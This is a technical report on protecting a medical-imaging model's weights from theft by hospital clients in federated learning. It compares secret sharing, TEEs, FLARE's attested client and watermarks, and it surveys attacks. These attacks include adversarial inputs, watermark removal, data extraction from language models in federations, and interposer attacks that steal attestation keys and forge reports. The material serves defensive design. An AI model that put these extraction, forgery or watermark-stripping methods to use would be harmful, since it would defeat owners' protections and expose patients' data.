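The value of an early copy depends mostly on the weights the training started from. If the vendor began with random weights, the model from the first round is nearly worthless. If it began with a public model, the attacker gets little beyond what they could have downloaded anyway. But if the vendor had already trained the model on its own scans, the first download may contain most of what the vendor wants to protect, and protections that start in later rounds would not prevent that loss.

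A copy from the middle of training is less accurate than the final model, but the thief can keep training it on their own data. DeepSteal gives some indirect evidence that this works, since a small part of the training data was enough to turn incomplete weights into a fairly accurate copy. Each hospital in the example is in a stronger position, because it holds a tenth of all the data and would start from a complete set of weights.

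The vendor could estimate the value of a stolen copy by measuring how much it helps one hospital:

$$G_t = A_t - A_{\text{alone}}$$

Here $A_t$ is the accuracy a single hospital reaches if it takes the global model from round $t$ and finishes the training on its own scans. $A_{\text{alone}}$ is the accuracy it reaches without the vendor's model, and $G_t$ is the thief's gain. Suppose a hospital could reach 80% alone, 82% with the model from round 5, 90% with the model from round 50 and 91% with the final model from round 100. These numbers are invented, but accuracy often rises quickly at first and slowly later. A hospital that left the project halfway through would keep 10 of the 11 percentage points it could gain from the final model. The vendor could measure these accuracies in a small trial with its own data before deciding which rounds need protection.

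The final model is still the most valuable for some purposes because it is the version the vendor sells. A thief who copies it can offer the same product or study how it will behave in use. A client that stays until the end gets this version and all the earlier ones. It could also try to spoil the shared model while keeping a good copy for itself, but it would then have to alter its updates, not just copy the model.

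### What a thief can do with the weights

The most obvious uses of a stolen model are selling it and running it without paying. Liang and Wang note that a thief may first train the copy a little further on local data, or remove some of its less important weights, to destroy any hidden mark that identifies the owner. The model can remain usable after either change.

A thief can also search for inputs that fool the model. Training changes the weights to reduce the error, whereas this search leaves the weights alone and changes the input to increase the error. One common method repeats the step

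$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(w; x, y))\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $w$ the stolen weights and $\ell$ the model's error. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows how to change each pixel to make the error grow, $\alpha$ is the size of the step, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ keeps every pixel within a distance $\epsilon$ of its original value. Rakin and colleagues used seven steps and let each pixel change by about 3% of its range. With the exact weights, this reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.2% to zero.

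An inexact copy may be less useful for this purpose on larger images. When Rakin and colleagues tested 112 by 112 pixel images of traffic signs, the original model correctly classified 43.5% of the altered images when the attacker had an inexact copy, compared with 4.3% when the attacker had the exact weights. A client in a federation receives the exact weights, so larger scans would not give the vendor this protection.

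Finally, the global models from successive rounds can reveal something about other clients' data. With ten equal hospitals, the change in the global model is the average of ten updates. A hospital knows its own update, $\Delta_1$, and can subtract it:

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=2}^{10} \Delta_k = \frac{10\,(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \Delta_1}{9}$$

The result is the average update of the other nine hospitals. With only two hospitals in the federation, it would be the other hospital's exact update. Published attacks can reconstruct training images from a single client's update, but averaging nine updates makes this harder.

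In *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what a dishonest client could learn about other clients from the global models alone. Four clients trained language models on emails for 60 rounds. The attacker gave the model the first 80% of an email from the training data and asked it to write the rest. For a model with eight billion weights, the completion was almost identical to the original in 0.4% of cases during the first ten rounds and 1.5% during the last ten. Some of these endings may have been standard phrases that any language model could guess, but that doesn't easily explain why the matches became more common during training.

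The attack was stronger when the attacker had two successive versions of the model. Guo, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to each possible next word, and favoured the words whose probability had risen. In one test with the eight-billion-weight model, this increased the leakage by 21.4%. A model that outlines tumours does not write out its training data, so these figures are little help in estimating how much of a hospital's scans would leak. A more relevant risk for the hospitals is *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *TEESlice* that membership inference was 1.37 times as accurate when the attacker had the weights as when they could see only the model's answers.

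### Copying the weights and cloning through queries

An attacker can also imitate a model without reading any memory, by sending it many inputs and training a new model on the answers. Li and colleagues describe this as inaccurate when the service returns only labels, and say it usually takes tens of thousands of queries, while an attacker with the weights needs hardly any. In their experiments, which allowed few queries, the stolen model was 4.57 times as accurate when the attacker had the weights as when the attacker had only labels.

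The vendor should list cloning separately in its threat model, because protecting the memory does not prevent it. The hospitals in the example will use the finished model through the vendor's online service, so they could try to clone it by querying it even if the weights stayed secret. The vendor can make this harder by limiting how many queries each hospital may send and by returning no more detail than doctors need. Neither measure would help against a hospital that had already saved the weights during training.

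## Choosing a way to keep the model from being copied

A vendor that wants to keep its weights secret has to decide how much of the model to expose to each hospital during training. It could give the hospitals the whole model and rely on a contract. It could split the model between machines so that no single machine holds all of it, or run all or part of the training inside a TEE. It could also accept that hospitals can copy the model and hide marks in it that help trace a leak.

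| Option | What a dishonest client can still see | Slowdown of training | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract alone | the whole model, every round | none | none |
| Secret sharing | numbers that look random, unless the wrong parties combine theirs | probably large, but not measured against ordinary training | small in tests on small models |
| TEE around the whole training process | its own data, logs, message sizes | roughly 10–25% in a confidential virtual machine | none |
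| TEE around some layers | all the other layers | up to threefold | none or some loss, depending on the method |
| Watermark | the whole model, every round | usually some extra training | little in most tests |

A contract gives the vendor grounds to sue, but NVIDIA notes that agreements between organisations cannot prevent malicious behaviour during training. The vendor could enforce the contract only if it later found a stolen model and could show who had leaked it, so a contract is much more useful with a watermark.

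### Splitting the model between machines

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that look random on their own. To share a weight $X$ between two machines, the vendor writes it as a whole number, draws a random number $[X]_1$ and chooses $[X]_2$ so that

$$X = [X]_1 + [X]_2 \pmod{2^n}$$

where $n$ is the number of bits, and the sum starts again from zero when it reaches $2^n$. With four bits, the weight 5 might become 11 and 10, because 21 is 5 more than 16. Neither 11 nor 10 alone gives any information about the 5.

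Two machines can add shared numbers by each adding its own shares. Multiplication is harder. To multiply $X$ by $Y$, the machines first need shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c$. They reveal $E = X - a$ and $F = Y - b$ to each other, which is safe because $a$ and $b$ are random, and then use

$$XY = EF + Fa + Eb + c$$

Each machine can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself. The machines can handle whole matrices the same way, but they must exchange messages for every layer and every batch, which makes training slow.

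*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) uses this method to hide the model from the clients. Two servers each hold one share of the global model. In every round, one server pairs the clients, and the two clients in a pair receive different shares. They also exchange shares of their training data, train together on the shares and return the results to the servers, which average them without seeing the weights. If the clients were hospitals, each would have to send its partner a random-looking share of its scans.

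FuSeFL assumes that clients may be curious but follow the protocol, and that at least one server is trustworthy. It does not defend against poisoning. It also assumes that partners can't collude, because the trusted server passes on all their messages and hides their identities. That is a weak assumption with only ten hospitals. If the server drew the pairs at random, two hospitals that had agreed to collude would be partners in about one round out of nine. They could add up their shares after every round and see whether the result was a working model. FuSeFL tries to separate likely colluders by scoring each pair for links such as shared ownership, but a secret agreement would not affect the score.

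An earlier system, AriaNN-FL, splits the model between the server and the clients. Hospitals that collude would still lack the server's share, so it fits the vendor's problem better. But the server has to take part in every client's training. In tests with 16,000 clients, Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini found FuSeFL up to 13.6 times as fast as AriaNN-FL, mainly because AriaNN-FL's server could train with only a few clients at once. Ten hospitals would not overload a 16-core server, so FuSeFL would lose most of that advantage.

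These tests compare secure systems only with one another, so they don't show how much slower either is than ordinary training. The networks were small, built to recognise handwritten digits, and all the participants ran on a single four-core machine. Training a model with 100 million weights over hospital internet connections would be much harder. On the simplest network, the two versions of FuSeFL reached 96.4% and 97.2% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for secret-shared training without federation. On a third network, they reached 99.0% and 99.2%, compared with 99.2%. The small loss therefore seems to come mostly from federated training rather than secret sharing.

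Homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine calculate directly with encrypted numbers, is another way to hide the model. According to Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, it often slows training by several orders of magnitude.

### Why a confidential virtual machine is not enough by itself

Suppose the vendor sends each hospital a virtual machine image that contains the training code, and the hospital starts it as a confidential virtual machine. The machine's memory is encrypted, but the image was on the hospital's disk before the machine started. The administrator could add a line to the training program that writes the weights to a shared folder, then start the machine.

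Attestation might not reveal the change. NVIDIA explains that the hardware's checks normally go only as far as the kernel, the core of the operating system, and don't cover programs on the disk. The fingerprint would still match, and the vendor would send the model to the altered program. The administrator might not need to alter anything if the machine accepted logins or saved unencrypted checkpoints to the hospital's disk.

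FLARE's protected client closes these gaps with a chain of checks. The project's administrator builds the image on a trusted computer and encrypts its main disk. The decryption key and the expected fingerprint, or reference value, go to a remote "trustee service". The hospital then receives the image and starts it, which sets off the following steps:

1. The processor measures the boot. It computes a fingerprint of the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small bundle of files that the kernel loads first. On AMD processors, the default fingerprint covers only the firmware, so FLARE's design switches on a setting that adds the rest.
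2. A small attesting program called InitApp starts before the training software. It sits inside the bundle, so the fingerprint covers it too. If it were elsewhere on the disk, the hospital could replace it without changing the fingerprint.
3. InitApp sends the signed fingerprint to the trustee service, which compares it with the reference value.
4. If the two match, the service releases the disk key. Only then can the machine read the main disk, which holds the operating system and the training software. It also checks protected parts of the disk for alterations.
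5. A second attestation covers both the processor and the GPU. InitApp doesn't use the GPU, so the first check left it out. Without the second check, the training program might send the weights to a GPU whose protection was off.
6. The training starts on a machine that nobody can log in to. The image has no administrator accounts, remote login or console access, and its firewall blocks every port except those that the project needs, such as the connection to the federated learning server.

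An administrator who wants to add a line to the training program now needs the disk key. To get the key, they need an unaltered InitApp, because any change would alter its fingerprint. They can't undo the lockdown either, because its settings are on the encrypted disk. FLARE also turns off swap files and keeps temporary files in protected memory, which removes two of the ways to recover weights from disk.

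NVIDIA trusts the image's builder and the trustee service. It also assumes that one check of the processor is enough to secure the start-up, and leaves later checks to FLARE, in which the clients and the server periodically attest to each other. The TEE has to withstand physical attacks and side channels. A bug or backdoor in the training program could still leak the model, so NVIDIA requires a review of all code before it goes into the image and allows no custom code afterwards. Hospitals also have reason to insist on this review, because they can't look inside the machine while it processes their scans.

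### What protecting the whole process costs

A TEE runs the same calculations as an ordinary machine, so it should not affect the model's accuracy. *A Performance Analysis for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, Colonnelli and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this for SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. Running the complete OpenFL training process in SGX, on three clients and a server, took about twice as long as usual. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella, 2025) repeated the experiment in confidential virtual machines with Intel's newer TDX, which was much faster.

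Both experiments used ordinary processors without GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs for the firm Confidential.ai. They ran every task on the same machine with and without the protection. Their training figures are the ones relevant to a federation, since the inference figures apply to a finished model answering queries.

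| Task | Protection | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training small image models | SGX, no GPU | about 2× | Casella and colleagues |
| Training small image models | TDX, no GPU | 13% or 25%, depending on the model | Casella |
| Training language models with 41 and 43 billion weights | TDX and eight B200 GPUs | 13% and 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training the 41-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers | the same | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
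| Inference with well-tuned software | TDX and one to eight B200 GPUs | about 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference with standard software | TDX and one B200 GPU | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |

Most of the delay with SGX came from the software that lets ordinary programs run inside it. Casella reports that training one image model took 121 minutes without protection and 213 minutes with this software but outside the enclave. Moving the training into the enclave added only three minutes. TDX doesn't need this software, and on a newer machine the same training took 78 minutes with TDX and 70 without it. Encrypted connections added another eight minutes. But the vendor has to trust more software with TDX, because everything inside the virtual machine can reach the model.

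The slowdown also depends on how the model is built. With TDX, it was 13% for a model with 11 million weights and 25% for one with only 1.5 million. Casella suggests that the smaller model slowed down more because it has three times as many layers, and OpenFL sends models one layer at a time.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs caused the whole slowdown in training on the B200 server. The hospitals' model would fit on one GPU, so it would avoid this slowdown, although Asad and Grunseid did not measure training on a single GPU. Two smaller delays would remain. Encrypted data travels to the GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, so a 17-megabyte batch of scans would take just under two milliseconds. Each instruction to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In an artificial inference test with 181 instructions per step, this made the program take 2.4 times as long, but bundling the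 instructions reduced the slowdown to 4%. A hospital might see a similar difference between poorly tuned and well-tuned training software.

None of these experiments measured FLARE's protected client, which currently runs on AMD processors. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time for start-up and attestation. This omission matters little if the machine starts once and trains for days, but more if it restarts often.

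### Protecting only some of the layers

Many devices have too little protected memory for a whole model. ARM's TrustZone, the TEE in many phones, typically gives a program only 3 to 5 megabytes, about 1% of the size of the hospitals' weights. Ordinary consumer GPUs have no TEE. Designers have therefore tried running the training in protected memory one piece at a time, or protecting only the layers that seem most sensitive.

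PPFL takes the first approach, training the model one layer at a time inside the TEE so that each layer fits. Casella and colleagues write that this triples the training time and affects accuracy. An early layer in PPFL can't adapt to later layers as it would in ordinary training, which adjusts all the layers together.

*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) describes GradSec, which takes the second approach. It has a fixed mode, which always protects the same layers, and a changing mode, which protects different layers in different rounds. For a five-layer image model, the researchers found that protecting the second and fifth layers was enough to block two attacks on the training data. An older system, DarkneTZ, could protect only neighbouring layers, so it had to protect four of the five. Compared with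 DarkneTZ, GradSec's fixed mode reduced training time by 8% and its changing mode by 57%. GradSec doesn't change the calculation, so accuracy should stay the same.

GradSec is designed to protect data and would be a poor defence against model theft. In its fixed mode, the client can read three of the five layers in every round. The changing mode is worse, because a client that saved the visible layers each time would soon have all five, though from slightly different rounds.

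Hiding a few important layers leaves an incomplete model that doesn't work, but an attacker can fill the gaps with weights from a public pre-trained model. Developers often train such a model further on private data, so many of its weights remain close to the private ones. The attacker can then train the filled-in model on a small number of answers from the private model. Li and colleagues tested this attack on finished models, using five published methods that protected early layers, middle layers, late layers, the largest weights or the steps between layers.

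| What the attacker could see | Accuracy of the stolen model, relative to an attack that sees only labels |
|---|---|
| Only labels (whole model in a TEE) | 1× |
| The unprotected parts, with one of the five methods | 3.85–4.56× |
| The whole model | 4.57× |

The best of the five methods was therefore only slightly better than no protection. The same was true when the attacker tried to find out whether a particular example had been in the training data. Protecting more layers helped, but the right number depended on the model and dataset, so a vendor would need expensive tests to find it. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to training the whole model on private data before dividing it, because by then the private information has spread through all the weights.

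Their own system, TEESlice, divides the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged outside the TEE and adds small private "slices", the only parts that learn from private data. It then shrinks the slices as far as it can without losing much accuracy. The TEE has to encrypt the numbers that pass between it and the GPU, since an attacker who saw enough of a slice's inputs and outputs could work out its weights. In the tests, TEESlice was as secure as keeping the whole model in a TEE, with about a tenth of the computation and no measurable loss of accuracy.

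These results are for inference, and Li and colleagues did not test TEESlice in a federation. A vendor that built its tumour model on a public one could try dividing it the same way, but the hospitals would have to train the slices inside their TEEs. If the vendor started from its own secret weights, there would be no public part to leave outside the TEEs.

### Tracing a leak with watermarks

FedCIP, the method that Liang and Wang propose, stores a watermark in the signs of selected weights. The server gives each client its own region of the model. With a million weights and ten clients, each region has 100,000 weights. The client chooses positions in its region and, after training, changes each chosen weight $w$ to

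$$\tilde{w} = w + \beta\,(b - s)$$

where $b$ is the value it wants to store, either $+1$ or $-1$, $s$ is the current sign of the weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the mark. If the sign is already right, the weight stays the same. If a weight of 0.03 has to store $-1$ and $\beta$ is 0.5, it becomes $-0.97$. To read the mark, the vendor checks how many signs in a suspicious model match the stored values.

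FedCIP divides the training into cycles of one or more rounds. Each cycle has a new mark and a different selection of clients, so the mark in a leaked model shows which clients had that version. If the server selects a fraction $C$ of $K$ clients for each cycle, Liang and Wang estimate the number of suspects after $n$ leaks as

$$N = K C^n$$

With ten clients and half of them in each cycle, the expected number of clients present in every leaked cycle falls from 5 after one leak to about 0.6 after four. The paper treats this as enough to identify the thief, which is too optimistic. The thief is in all four groups by definition, but if the server picks five of the ten clients at random each time, there is about a one in three chance that at least one innocent client is too.

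The method would not work for the ten hospitals as they train now. They all take part in every round, so $C$ is 1 and the number of suspects stays at ten. The vendor would have to leave some hospitals out of each round and then find several leaked versions.

*Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* and *EmbTracker* avoid this problem by marking each copy individually, so a single leaked copy can be enough to trace the leak. The vendor can check a suspicious online service by sending it test inputs, whereas FedCIP requires access to the weights. The marks must be different enough that one hospital's copy doesn't respond to another hospital's test inputs. The server must also be able to alter each copy. Encryption prevents this in some federations, and Liang and Wang designed FedCIP for those.

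Two hospitals could also try to hide the source by averaging their copies or mixing layers from both. *BlackCATT* (2026) reports that simple individual marks identified a single thief well but failed to find the culprits when clients colluded. The paper proposes a method that resists collusion better, but warns that a thief might choose a slightly less accurate model from an earlier round, when the mark is weaker. The thief could find this worthwhile because a model from halfway through training may already provide most of the benefit.

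Thieves can also try to remove a mark. FedCIP's marks remained intact after 50 more rounds of training. When Liang and Wang zeroed as many as half of the weights, the share of matching signs fell by no more than five percentage points. The marks had little effect on the models' accuracy.

Watermarks that rely on test inputs did less well in Sakhnovych (2024), *Black-box Model Watermarking in Federated Learning*. She trained models to give planted answers to trigger images. This usually didn't affect their accuracy on ordinary images, though a few runs with a small model failed completely. She counted a removal as successful if the model gave fewer than 47% of the planted answers and lost less than five percentage points of accuracy on its real task. Deleting unimportant weights succeeded in 21 of 94 attempts. A stronger attack, which reconstructed likely trigger images and trained the model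 to forget them, succeeded in 37 of 95.

Clients in a federation have a further advantage because they see many versions of the model. Sakhnovych tested a method in which the server adds the mark, and removed it in up to 26 of 47 cases with a model from one round and in up to 30 with models from two. Strengthening the mark as the model improved made this attack less successful, but another version of the attack still worked in up to 32 of 48 cases. The server usually marked the model before it became accurate. When a client added the mark, averaging with the other clients' updates weakened it, and some fairly accurate early models had little or no protection. These marks prove ownership and are the same in every copy, so the results are only indirect evidence about marks that identify one client.

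### What suits the ten hospitals

If the vendor starts from weights it has already trained on its own scans, a confidential virtual machine with all of FLARE's steps is the best fit. It hides the whole model even from two hospitals that work together, and the slowdown is likely to be acceptable. The cost of hardware may be a bigger obstacle. FLARE's design needs an NVIDIA H100 or Blackwell GPU, and Li and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in June 2024, compared with less than $2,000 for a fast consumer card. One GPU for each of ten hospitals would therefore cost about $300,000 instead of less than $20,000.

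The vendor can't save much by protecting only the hospitals it trusts least. NVIDIA allows federations in which some sites use the protected client and others don't, but every hospital receives the same global model. A single hospital on an ordinary machine could copy all of it, so the vendor would have to trust that hospital's administrators completely or leave the hospital out. If too few hospitals can afford the hardware, the vendor can rely only on contracts and individually marked copies, and should avoid starting from weights it can't risk having copied.

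## Testing whether hardware-protected memory holds

A vendor that pays for confidential virtual machines at ten hospitals relies on the hardware to stop each server's owner from reading the virtual machine's memory. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection on Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000. The attacks worked without breaking the encryption, because someone who watches or redirects encrypted memory traffic can still learn secrets from it.

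### Why encrypted memory leaks

Server processors encrypt memory in small blocks, so that they can read or change one block without processing the rest. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the usual method as

$$c = P(v \oplus m) \oplus m, \qquad m = T(a)$$

Here $v$ is the content of a block and $a$ is its address. $T$ turns the address into a mask $m$, $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits, and $P$ encrypts the result with a secret key. The memory chip stores the ciphertext $c$. The method is *deterministic*, meaning that equal contents at the same address give equal ciphertexts as long as the key stays the same.

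An observer can therefore tell when a block returns to an earlier value, even without decrypting anything. If a block has only a few possible values, an attacker can learn the ciphertext of each one and recognise it later. This would work poorly for reading the tumour model's weights directly, because a 16-byte block holds four of them and has $2^{128}$ possible values, far too many to learn. Secret keys are more exposed, because a program that signs messages may repeatedly fetch values from a small table, in an order that depends on the key.

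Encryption also doesn't guarantee that a block is up to date. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that the server processors in the first two attacks decrypted old ciphertext that had been put back into memory, because they had no check to detect it.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers used a stronger method, mixing in a value that changed at every write so that equal contents gave different ciphertexts. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that servers switched to deterministic encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The hospitals' training process would not fit in 512 megabytes, since the weights, gradients and Adam's averages alone take up 1.6 gigabytes.

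Memory addresses can leak information too. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access could follow which parts of memory a protected program used, because the addresses travel to the memory chips unencrypted. These access patterns can depend on a model's weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes how to recover weights from SGX enclaves through the memory accesses of activation functions, the simple functions that a network applies to each layer's results. Versions whose memory accesses depend on their input are common in popular machine-learning software. An administrator can also time a program's steps, which can reveal the number and types of layers in a model.

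### Three attacks on server memory

All three attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attacker has to open the server to install it. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the one before it.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
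| Protection defeated | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | about $1,000 | under $50 | under $1,000 |
| What the attacker gained | key that signs attestation reports | contents of SGX memory, and a genuine AMD report for an altered virtual machine | Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

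WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the memory. According to Keysight, the team wrote known values, recorded their ciphertexts and used these as a codebook to recover the signing key.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also interfered with the memory, using an interposer that made two addresses point to the same location. The researchers could then move ciphertext from a victim's enclave into one they controlled, where the processor decrypted it. This let them read and change anything in SGX memory, which would include a model's weights. KU Leuven warns that data-centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

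TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, which the newest protected servers use. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD Zen 5 processors that have "ciphertext hiding", a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. The feature doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the memory traffic directly.

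The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which a hospital administrator already has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives a time of about 15 minutes, or up to 45 for WireTap. Even the longest of these would fit into a maintenance visit. When the researchers announced TEE.fail, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

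### How a stolen key becomes a forged report

The stolen keys are more dangerous to the vendor than the memory contents the researchers read. Attestation on Intel servers depends on a chain of signatures: Intel certifies a provisioning key in each machine, the provisioning key certifies an attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key from a server whose software was fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation key and sign any report without using a TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

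Suppose the ten hospitals trained on Intel servers, and an administrator at one of them stole such a key. The administrator could run altered software on an ordinary machine and sign a report containing the fingerprint that the vendor expects. The vendor's checking service would find a match and release the secrets meant for the TEE. The administrator could then read the global model in every round, change the training code and return any update. The breach of confidentiality would therefore also compromise integrity, unless the design keeps integrity independent of secrets in memory, as ExclaveFL is intended to do. The administrator would need only a few minutes inside the server, because the key would still work after the interposer was removed.

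Each processor has its own key, so a stolen key exposes only one machine's identity. But Keysight points out that a verifier cannot tell whether a report comes from the real machine or from someone who has copied its key. If the vendor accepted reports from any genuine Intel processor, a key stolen from an unrelated server could be enough to impersonate a protected client.

FLARE's protected client runs on AMD, which handles attestation differently from Intel's SGX and TDX. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them. On AMD, a separate security processor signs the reports. Battering RAM bypassed this protection on DDR4 machines by replaying the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate virtual machine while an altered one was starting. The security processor then signed a report that described the altered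 machine as genuine.

On Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, while it was running inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's attestation key. If the key that identifies a hospital to the server leaked this way, and the server required no other proof, the attacker could receive the global model and send false updates.

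*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) shows that software alone can break the attestation of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version from a secret seed, applying a one-way function fewer times for newer versions, so outdated firmware cannot compute a newer version's key. Shen and Qin extracted the seed itself, which lets an attacker forge reports for every firmware version, including versions that AMD releases later to fix other flaws. The attack assumes full control of the host and its firmware, which a hospital's administrator would have.

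Checking a GPU's attestation adds little protection once an attacker can forge the CPU's. Chuang and colleagues forged an Intel report and presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if that GPU were in theirs. They then ran programs without any TEE protection.

### Recovering a model from repeated ciphertexts

An attacker may not need a signing key to get a useful copy of a model. HyperTheft uses only the record of which memory writes left the ciphertext unchanged. Such writes are common because many activation functions give the same result for different inputs. ReLU, a popular one, turns every negative number into zero.

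The attacker first trains small models on images of the same general type, such as X-rays, and records the repeats as each one runs. Another network learns to turn such a record into weights for a working model. Finally, the attacker records the repeats from the protected model and gives them to this network. Yuan and colleagues did not need to query the protected model, know its structure or have images of the conditions it had learned to recognise.

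The recovered weights are not the original ones. They belong to a simpler model that performs the same task, usually a little less well.

| Task and protected model | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, two classes, ResNet | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Handwritten digits, two classes, ResNet | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Small photographs, two classes, ResNet | 90–95% | 78–82% |
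| Photographs, ten classes, ResNet, one copy per class | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 copies per class voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

An attacker can also use a copy as a starting point for further training. Matching the original by queries alone took a number of queries equal to at least 80% of the original's training images. Starting from the recovered weights reduced this to about 15%. A hospital could do this training with its own labelled scans, so even an imperfect copy could save it much of the work.

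The copies also leaked some information about patients. In a membership inference test on chest X-rays, an attacker with a copy was right about 60% of the time, compared with about 72% with the original weights and 50% by random guessing.

These results are only indirect evidence about the hospitals. Yuan and colleagues attacked finished models rather than models in training, mostly on simple classification tasks. They also simulated most of the recordings, because the recording tool did not yet work with AMD's latest firmware. A model that outlines tumours in large scans would be harder to imitate than one that chooses between two classes. However, constantly changing weights might be less of an obstacle for HyperTheft than for DeepSteal, since HyperTheft needs only a single run of a two-class model.

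In practice, an attacker mainly needs access to the ciphertext. On older AMD servers, the host's software can read it, so an administrator could record the repeats without physical access to the machine. Newer AMD processors and Intel's TDX block software from reading it, which leaves only physical attacks. Yuan and colleagues suggest a software defence that adds a tiny amount of random noise to a model's intermediate results so that they rarely repeat. They expect the noise to have little effect on accuracy but did not measure it.

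### What the manufacturers promise

The manufacturers do not regard the three interposer attacks as failures of their products. Intel considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of what its memory encryption protects against, and decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fixes because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

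A fix would be difficult. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor after sale, cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. The newer Xeons have an optional integrity mode, which Intel recommends as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel does not claim that the mode protects against attacks that only observe ciphertext, such as WireTap and TEE.fail.

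Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a business that rents servers in a guarded data centre. Its main concern is the software and the remote administrators, and the data centre keeps strangers away from the hardware. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. His objection fully applies to the ten hospitals, because they own the machines and hold the keys to the server rooms.

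TRUDA has the same mismatch. It is meant to withstand physical access to the memory chips, but it runs on AMD processors, and AMD excludes such attacks from its threat model.

A TEE in a hospital still stops network intruders and administrators who attack only through software, provided the processor has no flaw like Milan's. Stealing the model then requires someone to buy equipment, open a server and carry out a difficult attack, which most hospital employees would never try. But $1,000 is a small sum compared with the price of a good medical model, so the vendor should not describe the model as secret from a determined hospital.

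### Clients in a hospital and clients in a cloud

The vendor could reduce the physical risk by having each hospital rent a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company. The hospital would control its data and decide whether to take part, but its staff could not touch the hardware.

| | Hospital's server room | Third party's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the machine or change its firmware | hospital staff | cloud company's staff |
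| What a dishonest hospital needs for an interposer attack | equipment and skill | the same, plus help from inside the cloud company |
| What the vendor must verify | that hospital staff cannot open the machine | that the machine really is in the cloud |
| Where the scans are during training | inside the hospital | in the cloud company's data centre |

The last row is a drawback because many hospitals join a federation so that scans never leave the building, and some may refuse to upload them even to encrypted memory. Everyone must also trust the cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards and biometric locks at Google's data centres. But according to the article, governments can order a cloud company to hand over data and to keep the order secret, and Google could plant a backdoor in the firmware that starts a protected machine.

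Moving to a cloud helps only if the vendor can confirm the move. An ordinary attestation report shows the type of processor and the software but not the location, so a hospital could claim to use a cloud while running the client in its basement. According to the same article, Microsoft's Azure supplies a certificate showing that a machine runs in its cloud. Google did not supply one for standard TDX and SEV-SNP machines, although work on this was reportedly under way. Amazon's Nitro signs its own reports, but it does not encrypt memory to protect it from Amazon's staff.

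Other methods link an attestation report to a particular owner. AMD lets registered cloud companies sign reports with their own key, and Intel lets any owner of its servers certify them with "platform ownership endorsements". Sakurai proposes a similar certificate that works across manufacturers. The organisation that manages a machine signs its processor's unique number, and the verifier compares this with the number in the report. The check added only about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. It would stop an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one in a trusted data centre.

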